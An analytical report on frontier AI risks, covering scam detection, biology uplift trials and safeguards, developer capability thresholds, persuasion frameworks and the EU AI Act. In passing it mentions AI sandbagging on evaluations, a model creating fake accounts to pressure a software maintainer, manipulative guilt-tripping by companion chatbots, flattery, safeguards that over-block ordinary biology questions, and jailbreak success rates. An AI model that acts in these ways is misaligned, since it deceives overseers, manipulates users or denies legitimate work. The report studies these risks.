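AI can also recognise scams. When Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, it caught 97% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. However, 18 emails are far too few to estimate how often the model would raise false alarms in practice.

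Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem. The university in the GPT-4 study delivered about 30 million emails in 90 days and later removed about 41,000 phishing emails from inboxes. A filter that caught 97% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 40,000 correct alarms and 300,000 false ones, and staff might soon ignore it.

Long scams are harder to detect because each message can look harmless. Gressel and colleagues tested filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly identified any of them. Meta's filter caught 98% of invented tax scams, which contain more obvious threats. The researchers suggest looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. This might work better, but it would require scanning people's private messages over a long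 period.

Another option is to warn victims during the scam. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment on AI alerts during a simulated call from a fake prosecutor. Participants watched the call on video, so they did not face the pressure a real victim would. Banks can also intervene, without reading any messages, when a customer suddenly sends a large sum to a new account.

Exchanges and regulators use market surveillance software to look for suspicious trades, such as an account buying a little-known share just before a false story spreads and selling it at the peak. Language models could help investigators connect those trades to posts across many sites and languages. A match would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove manipulation, since the trader may have been lucky.

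Binance is investing more in AI-enabled detection after the theft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack*. A detection system may need access to a lot of sensitive information, so it could become a target too. Binance will have to prevent attackers from taking over the system and using it against the company, as they did with its existing AI tools.

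## How much do frontier models help biological research and its misuse?

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the clearest examples of AI helping biological research. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing it, used AI to identify a protein to target and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the company found the drug candidate in 18 months and finished the first safety tests within 30 months of starting the project.

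The next trial had 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 who took the largest single dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while the 17 who took a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less, as PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports. This is promising, but the comparison involves only 35 people, and the trial mainly tested safety. A Phase 3 trial began dosing on 9 September 2026 and will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients over a year. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

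Insilico built its AI platform specifically for drug discovery, so rentosertib is not evidence about general-purpose models. Those models help researchers in other ways. Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports that Biomni, a maker of AI tools for biologists, uses the model to analyse biological data faster and to automate the design of experiments. The example shows that scientists find Claude useful, but it does not measure how useful.

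General models can also operate specialised tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, warns that this may let people use advanced biological tools with much less expertise. That would help a hospital researcher with no training in programming, but it might also help someone who intends harm.

### Why the same help could cause harm

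In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) explains why an AI developer can't simply divide biology into safe and dangerous topics. For example, developing a live vaccine involves growing the microbe it protects against, and a common blood-pressure drug came from snake venom.

Much of an expert's value lies in troubleshooting. If a student asks why the cells in a failed experiment died, a good answer might save weeks of work. The answer would be the same whether the student was working on a cancer treatment or something harmful, and the question alone may not reveal which.

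Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and rarely write down. Not having it has probably stopped some people who had access to scientific papers but no one to teach them. The worry is that a model could replace part of that teaching by answering repeated follow-up questions. A person would still need materials, equipment and time, and would have to avoid attracting attention.

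The relevant measure is uplift, or how much better people perform a task with a model than with the resources they already have. A model that repeats a textbook accurately may provide very little uplift, because people can already read the textbook.

### How researchers test for uplift

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions, and by 2025 frontier models had outscored experts on several that covered biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But specialists write these questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. A high score therefore doesn't show that a novice could use the knowledge.

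In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model under controlled conditions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of one such exercise. Two experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual restrictions and asked open-ended questions, as someone without specialised knowledge might. They found that the model struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. Their judgement is informative because few people have the expertise to make it. However, it rests on two people's experience, and outsiders can't check it because publishing the details could be dangerous.

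The same document describes a longer planning test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to design and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from mistakes. A simulation can show whether a model keeps track of a long project, but it may leave out the small physical difficulties that ruin real experiments. OpenAI also has no agreed threshold at which a result on this test would be concerning.

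Randomised laboratory trials provide the most direct evidence, because they compare how well people do real tasks with and without a model. These trials are slow and expensive, so the models they test are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

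Together, the five tasks resembled the process of making a virus, but they used one not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five people without it succeeded.

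| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell-growing task (regular attenders only) | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models reducing the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial was designed for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

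The models may have helped participants grow cells. The difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. This was one of several secondary outcomes, so the result could be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit that the main outcome was too demanding to detect. But they are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose the combined analysis after learning how few people had finished.

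One reason the benefit was small may be that seeing someone handle equipment teaches more than reading a description of it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. By the end of the trial, people with AI thought it had helped them less than they had thought in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

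### What the trial means for newer models

The result is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months. Blocked requests are unlikely to explain the result, because the developers had switched off the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous questions.

The study by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and developers have since replaced all of these several times. Newer models make fewer mistakes in many areas, and people have had more practice using AI. Better models might remove the main obstacle if it was the models' poor recommendations in 2025, but they might change much less if it was manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

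The trial also covers only beginners. Someone with a biology degree may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful questions, so the same model could help that person more. But even participants who completed the tasks would have been far from causing harm, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into a single project.

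Repeating the trial with current models would settle more than another set of test questions would. The new trial would need more participants or easier tasks, because the results would be just as hard to interpret if only nine people finished again.

### How developers judge their newest models

Developers have to decide on safeguards before such evidence exists, and they differ widely in how much they test. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic reported more than ten biological and chemical tests for Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek reported none for R1.

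Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two capability thresholds that the company uses. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. To reach the higher one, it must be able to replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached only the lower threshold, because its weaknesses limit how far it can substitute for such experts.

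In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The evidence included an exercise in which teams of experts used the model to produce research plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5.
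- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The model appears to save experts a great deal of time on reading and analysis, but it doesn't appear to give them good judgement about what will work. It cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. The time savings are less certain than the feasibility scores because they depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without the model.

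Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but notes that the company has not said what score would have changed it. He also doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before release. If each model does slightly better than the last, a developer can keep concluding that nothing important has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that the company also revised the higher threshold in August 2026. This revision makes it harder to compare judgements from before and after that date.

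Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places a model at the critical level if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A lower "tracked" level covers attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, Helen King, said that no model had reached the critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). In October, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached it.

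Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. A model that hid its ability would look safe on every other test, so any reassuring result depends on ruling this out.

### What to do when a threshold can't be ruled out

"We can't rule it out" is a weaker claim than "the model can do this". But adding safeguards may still be sensible even if a developer thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. Unnecessary safeguards would block some harmless questions, and the developer could relax them later. If the model is dangerous and the developer has left safeguards out, the harm may be impossible to undo.

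Anthropic followed this reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It called its stronger safeguards "a precautionary decision" because it could no longer rule out the danger given the model's improving test results. Google's framework leaves a similar margin by setting "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches that level, Google must produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model widely.

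Precautionary labels become less useful as models improve. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can no longer provide evidence that any of them is safe, and developers may apply the same label to almost everything they release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* treats even a model from the company's Instant range as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. That may be correct, but a label that covers most new models doesn't help anyone decide which ones need the most attention.

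Google's framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer relied on it, the model with the weakest safeguards would lower the standard for all the others.

### Safeguards and their cost to science

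The simplest safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and can stop a reply. Trusted access gives vetted researchers a version with fewer restrictions. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google is expanding similar access.

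Developers tend to apply stricter safeguards to biology than to persuasion, partly because a single successful misuse could harm a great many people. These safeguards mostly burden people with ordinary questions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, according to Constantin. Users reported that some sessions stopped partway through a task.

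Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the safeguards for all subjects combined affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect on users was uneven. A biologist might have found the model almost useless for work, while someone writing software might never have noticed the safeguards.

In August, Anthropic rewrote its classifiers' rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The reduction suggests that Anthropic considered most of the earlier switches unnecessary. It doesn't show how many of the questions still diverted are harmless, or whether the new rules miss dangerous questions more often.

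The new rules still block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Scientists in those fields often study dangerous things to protect people from them, so much of the remaining burden falls on them. Trusted access can reduce that burden, but applying takes time, and a well-known university will probably find it easier than a small laboratory to prove its good intentions.

### How well the safeguards hold

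Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures how often attempts to obtain help with biological weapons get past the safeguards of 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan added all three models to the tracker in November 2026.

Even at these low rates, a determined person can improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 47% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that monitors its users can close an account after the first few. How quickly a company notices repeated attempts may therefore matter as much as the per-attempt success rate.

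Getting past a model's safeguards also takes skill. In a Gray Swan contest in the same month, whose figures aren't specific to biology, 1,179 of 4,508 participants did so at least once. Even then, the model's answer may be wrong, and a novice may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

### When the users are scientists

Some of the most worrying users already have the training that the novices lacked. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). The company described five cases. Some of the scientists had used intermediaries or other means to reach models unavailable to them.

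The cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that it is impossible to know what connection, if any, the research had to a state programme. Armies also fund research on infectious diseases to protect their own troops. A scientist might hide their identity because the project is secret, or because they want the best available tool and can't get it legally. A separate 30-day search by Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", and most of them were ordinary civilian science.

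Vetting users would not easily resolve such cases. A trusted access scheme checks whether someone is a real scientist with a plausible reason for the work, and these people might well have passed. The developer would also need to judge the purpose of the research, which even Koblentz could not do without knowing more about the researchers, their funding and their institutions.

After Claude refused, one group turned to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not name the model or say whether it helped. A refusal may therefore only delay a determined group unless other developers refuse as well.

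Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on which AI model someone used. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and a supplier can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Because this check happens before the customer receives the DNA, it could stop someone who already had all the advice they needed. It causes some delay and paperwork for legitimate scientists. It also protects only against people who buy from a supplier that checks carefully, and Gounder lists DNA screening among the gaps in current US protections.

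## Which of these capabilities justify special oversight of frontier models?

Unlike DNA screening, special oversight of frontier models would place duties on the companies that build them, based on what the models can do. The lightest duty is to test for a capability and publish the results. A company might also have to let outsiders repeat the tests, add safeguards before release, or hold a model back until safeguards exist. A capability can justify testing even if it doesn't justify a ban on release.

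Supporters of oversight have several arguments, and each fits some capabilities better than others.

### Cheap influence and small models

AI can make a harmful act worth committing by lowering its cost, even if the AI is no more convincing than a person. Suppose a scam takes $20 of a worker's time per target, and one target in 500 loses $5,000. The scam brings in an average of $10 per target, so it loses money. If a model can hold the same conversations for $1 each with the same success rate, the scam earns $9 per target, or $900,000 from 100,000 targets.

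The argument is strongest for fraud, because criminals can contact strangers in bulk. It is weaker for elections, because campaigns spend much of their money getting voters to listen. Simon cites an estimate that a language model cuts the cost of persuading one voter by roughly a quarter to a half.

Low cost is a poor reason to single out frontier models. A fraudster wants the cheapest model that is good enough, which may be a small open one running on their own computer. In the UK experiments of 2025, a small open model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a rule that applied only above a certain size would miss it.

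Persuasion rules that apply only to frontier models seem to miss the smaller models that imitate them. A government could instead base duties on measured persuasiveness, or on how many people use a service, since a small model also needs an audience. Testing the largest models would still give some warning, because abilities that only the best models have today tend to appear in cheaper ones later. Focusing on the frontier makes more sense in biology, where the most capable models are also the most likely to provide real help.

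### People who never chose to use the model

Competition for customers gives a company little reason to protect people who never bought anything from it. Someone who dislikes a flattering chatbot can stop using it, and the company loses a customer. But a grandparent who gets a call from a cloned voice, or anyone who catches a disease that a model helped to create, has no such choice, and their losses don't reduce the developer's income.

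One objection to special oversight is that the law already prohibits misuse. Fraud is a crime whether a person or a model writes the messages, and so is rigging a share price. On this view, governments should spend their money on catching criminals, because new rules for models would mostly burden people who aren't committing crimes.

Existing law works best when a person intended the harm and the police can reach that person. Many scam operations and state-backed hackers are abroad. Sometimes there may be nobody to charge, as when trading algorithms keep profits high without any agreement to collude, or when a chatbot affirms a user's delusion because it was trained to be agreeable. Punishing someone after an epidemic would do little for the people who had caught the disease.

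The case for special oversight of frontier models is weakest in finance. The algorithms that learned to trade less aggressively in simulated markets were tables of numbers, which no definition of a frontier model would cover. A market regulator can also investigate suspicious trades without knowing what kind of software placed them.

### What developers know and the public doesn't

Developers can test a model months before anyone else sees it, study millions of real conversations, and run tests without the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software. Most outsiders can test only the released product, so they may mistake a refusal for an inability. Even OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what people might get a model to do.

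OpenAI also judges its own results. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework allows for outside testers and independent experts, but mostly at the company's discretion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on how to select external reviewers and what access to give them.

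A duty to publish would reduce the gap in knowledge, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose an old model persuades 35% of people to switch funds and a new one persuades 40%. A study with 100 people per model would detect that difference only about one time in ten. The company would need about 1,500 people per model to detect it four times in five. A company that preferred not to find a problem could comply with the rule by running the small study and truthfully reporting no significant change.

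Rules that require tests should also set standards for them, including a minimum size. Outside testers would also help, especially in biology, where full publication could be dangerous and a confidential check may be the only kind available.

### Harm that no one can undo

How long a government should wait for evidence depends on whether people can repair the harm. OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within three days. When a company can reverse a mistake that quickly, waiting for better evidence does fairly little harm. Nobody can reverse an epidemic that quickly, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence about biology than about persuasion.

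Persuasion can have permanent results too. In the contests with expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinion had disappeared when researchers asked again five to ten months later. But a vote still counts after the voter's opinion has changed back, and people rarely recover savings they have sent to a fraudster.

Critics can answer that precaution justifies almost any rule, because anyone can imagine an irreversible disaster. There is little evidence of real effects. Eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed opinions about basic income, and the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices completing its core biology tasks. Restrictions, by contrast, have already hindered people, such as the biologists whose ordinary questions went to a weaker model.

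The basic-income experiment tested for an effect among thousands of people and found very little, which is a good reason to worry less about that method of persuasion. Evidence is also thin on AI traders in real markets and on chatbots and psychosis, but that is because hardly anyone has been able to study them. This lack of research is a reason to collect data. It supports restrictions only if the possible harm is both very large and hard to repair, and of the four capabilities, biology best fits that description.

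### A few firms and the freedom to argue

Human persuaders disagree with each other, so their influence partly cancels out, but a popular chatbot can push all its users the same way. If 20 million voters used one and its owner shifted the votes of 1 in 100, that would change 200,000 votes. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of about 1 in 100 for covert persuasion, though they couldn't distinguish it from chance.

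Safety frameworks deal mainly with dangers other than a company deliberately slanting its own chatbot. Google defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a released or stolen model. It considers background checks and access limits enough for now to handle misuse by its own staff. Such controls might stop a rogue engineer, but they would not stop a company's leaders from slanting its chatbot.

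Giving a government the power to prevent this creates a new problem, because governments have a strong interest in what citizens believe, and a rule against harmful persuasion would need someone to decide which arguments a model may make. Persuasion includes an honest case for a new tax and advice to stop smoking. A limit on persuasiveness itself would be especially damaging. The instruction that worked best in the UK experiments was to supply facts and evidence, so such a limit might penalise a model for being informative.

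I would not say the objection favours leaving companies alone, though, since they restrict speech as well.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions limits on using the company's tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Those limits may be sensible, but they let a private company decide what political help people can get from a widely used product.

Rules that apply equally to every viewpoint would avoid much of the difficulty. For example, a government could require companies to disclose when they instruct a chatbot to promote one side. Disclosure did little to protect investors in the experiment with a bank's chatbot, but it would give journalists and auditors something to check.

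### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI and Google have weighed these considerations and reached different decisions about persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several categories, including persuasion. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the critical threshold as content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest". He describes the high threshold as roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI could release a medium-risk model, but had to reduce a high risk before release and a critical one before training the model further.

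The critical threshold doesn't specify how much the person has to lose. In the experiment with two index-fund providers, about two-thirds of people chose the worse one when a chatbot promoted it. That is well short of the threshold's "almost anyone", and the mistake cost them little. A model could therefore approach the threshold in a low-stakes test long before it could persuade people to make ruinous decisions.

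In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework and removed persuasion. It now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
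4. Net new: people could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI says persuasion does not meet them, but it doesn't specify which ones persuasion fails. It also argues that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions across society. It points to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for standards and state laws on recording where digital content came from.

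Such records could help people recognise a fake photograph of an explosion, but they would help much less with a chatbot's arguments, because the user already knows where those come from.

OpenAI promises to publish capability test results for each category it tracks, but persuasion is not one of them. Its framework mentions continuing research on persuasion and emotional wellbeing, but the company has not committed to releasing a persuasion score with each major model.

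Fortune (2025) reports that some safety experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others had concerns. OpenAI still studies part of the old category under "long-range autonomy", meaning a model's ability to carry out a long plan without human direction. This includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into helping an attack. Claude Mythos 5 attempted something similar when it created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

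OpenAI does not appear to have changed course since. In a separate document published in May 2026 on how its practices fit new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Why Google added manipulation

Google moved in the other direction five months after OpenAI's change. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical threshold for harmful manipulation, which it presents as applying the company's earlier research on manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" during interactions with the model in high-stakes situations, and if this would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale.

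Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) summarises the category as models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. Frontier models could already do that in experiments, but the category also requires high stakes and severe harm, so its threshold is much higher than the summary suggests.

Google kept the threshold in its April 2026 revision, still marked "exploratory". It calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and warns that the threshold may change substantially. The revision's lower, "tracked" level applies to biological and other weapons but not to manipulation. This leaves a gap, because much of the harm that current evidence makes plausible is less severe, such as bad investments and damaged relationships.

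Google agrees with part of OpenAI's reasoning. It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms, and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It therefore concludes that companies should not adopt very costly measures to prevent the theft of a manipulative model. OpenAI uses the speed and reversibility of a harm to decide whether to track it at all, whereas Google uses similar considerations to decide how strong the protection should be.

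I find Google's approach easier to defend on this point, since a slow harm still needs someone to watch for it.

Like Google, xAI tests for manipulation, which its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses as a dual-use capability alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

### The assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assesses harmful manipulation separately. It describes ways someone could misuse the model, compares the model's abilities with the critical threshold, and covers elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. The assessment also includes independent external testing, which matters because Google wrote the threshold and can revise it by itself.

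The comparison of manipulation with its threshold takes up about 11 pages, roughly twice as many as the equivalent for weapons. But only the weapons assessment has a separate section on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. The lack of one for manipulation could matter a good deal, since Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues about twice as often with simulated people as with real ones.

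The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cybersecurity and weapons, but none on manipulation. Testing whether a model's safeguards work is different from testing what the model can do, and it is especially hard for manipulation. This is because a filter has to distinguish a guilt trip from an honest appeal, whereas requests for dangerous laboratory help are a fairly clear target.

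### Mowshowitz's criticism of OpenAI

Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many of the problems of persuasion, and that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can fix as they arise. He objects to treating persuasion as one of those harms. People who have been persuaded may not want to undo the change, and may try to stop others from undoing it. A model at the old critical level could presumably also convince people that it had not reached it.

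Current models are far from this. In the conspiracy experiments, a second chatbot reversed the effect of the first within minutes. But a weaker version of the problem already exists, since Claude users who seemed to have adopted a false belief were unusually approving.

Mowshowitz's other main argument is that a preparedness framework is meant to track a danger before it becomes serious, so waiting until persuasion meets all five criteria may mean starting too late. He gave GPT-4 Turbo a low rating for persuasion, so he is not claiming that older models were dangerous persuaders.

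He also criticises the requirement for a specific path to harm, because it excludes dangers that nobody has thought of. The first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", which OpenAI removed. This criticism is harder to act on because a company can't set a threshold for an ability that nobody has described, though it can look for surprises in a new model.

OpenAI's own document best supports the criticism that the company did not use a middle option for persuasion. The framework lists "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. For these, OpenAI promises to study the possible harms, develop better tests and share summaries where feasible. It put nuclear and radiological capabilities on this list, but not persuasion.

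OpenAI says persuasion is not a tracked category because it doesn't meet the criteria, but that doesn't explain why persuasion is also missing from a list made for risks that fail the criteria. When Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's model o3 about the decision, the model's output included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's output is weak evidence, but the recommendation is reasonable because it would place little burden on OpenAI and wouldn't restrict anyone's speech.

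### The five criteria applied to all four capabilities

The table applies OpenAI's criteria to persuasion, psychological influence, financial manipulation and biology. The biology column follows from OpenAI's decision to track that category. In the other columns, entries rest on the experiments unless an asterisk marks them as judgements.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Psychological influence | Financial manipulation | Biology |
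|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, for example through a close election* | Yes, through many separate crises* | Yes, for example through a market panic* | Yes |
| Measurable | For opinions after a conversation, but not for effects on a country | For mild effects, but not for psychosis or suicide | In simulations, but not for AI traders in real markets | Yes |
| Severe | Uncertain* | Possible in total, but not as one event* | Possible, but far above recorded losses* | Yes |
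| Net new | Partly, because of the low cost* | Partly, because a chatbot is always available* | Mostly not* | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not, though an election result stands* | Deaths are permanent, but a company can correct its model* | A crash is immediate, but prices may recover* | Yes |

Even biology is less certain than its column suggests, because researchers can measure how well novices grow cells but not how many attacks a model would make possible. The case for strict safeguards rests mostly on the last three criteria. OpenAI requires such safeguards before release once a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

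Psychological influence exposes a weakness in the criteria. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and contributes to the deaths of one in 100,000 of them over several years. Those 5,000 deaths would count as severe. But there would be no single disaster, and the company could have prevented most of the deaths by correcting the model after the first few, provided it noticed them. This is a strong argument for requiring companies to monitor real conversations and report serious incidents, but a much weaker one for holding back a model before release.

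The evidence on persuasion supports regular tests with published results. Requiring developers to prove a model safe before release would be hard to justify while the measured effects of AI persuasion in ordinary life are so small and there is no agreed safe level of persuasiveness.

Financial manipulation is the weakest justification for special oversight of frontier models. The losses that the FBI linked to AI in 2025 were less than 1% of even $100 billion. The tariff rumour moved the value of US shares by far more than $100 billion, but only briefly. Banks can delay a suspicious transfer and exchanges can halt trading, whichever model the fraudster used. The model's developer may never see the trade.

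## What do existing and proposed laws require?

Legislators had human offenders or ordinary products in mind when they wrote most of the laws that apply to these harms. The newer rules for AI come mainly from the European Union and a few US states. They cover biological weapons more thoroughly than manipulation, and they barely address trading algorithms that learn to trade less aggressively.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

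Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025, whatever the size of the model. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide its ban on manipulation into four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
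2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

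There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The original proposal would not have covered most of what a chatbot does, because users can read everything it writes.

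The word "purposefully" does not mean that anyone has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines cover a model that learned to manipulate from its training data or by exploiting human feedback, which can also produce sycophancy. If the manipulation is incidental, the company is not in breach as long as it took suitable precautions.

The Act doesn't define "significant harm". The guidelines include physical, psychological and financial harm, and say authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort don't qualify. The effect on each individual must also be significant, so a chatbot that cost a million savers 2% each probably wouldn't be banned, although the total loss could be very large.

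### A companion app that uses guilt

Suppose a user says goodnight to a companion chatbot at 11 pm. The chatbot replies that it will be miserable alone, and the user stays until midnight.

The company has clearly placed an AI system on the market, and guilt probably counts as a manipulative technique, since it exploits a psychological weakness. It is less certain that guilt impairs the user's decision enough, because the guidelines require a substantial effect and many adults would ignore one such message. But De Freitas and colleagues found that such tactics can keep people chatting well after they have said goodbye, which would help an authority argue that the effect is more than minor.

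The case would probably depend on the harm done. An hour of lost sleep is not enough, but it could be if the same thing happened every night until the user stopped seeing friends and became suicidal. Under the guidelines, a companion app can break the law if it makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, but not merely by being humanlike and engaging.

An authority can act before anyone is harmed, but it must show that harm is reasonably likely. The company could reply that lonely people use companion apps more, and that the app didn't make them lonely. Existing studies of heavy users can't show whether heavy use causes loneliness or results from it.

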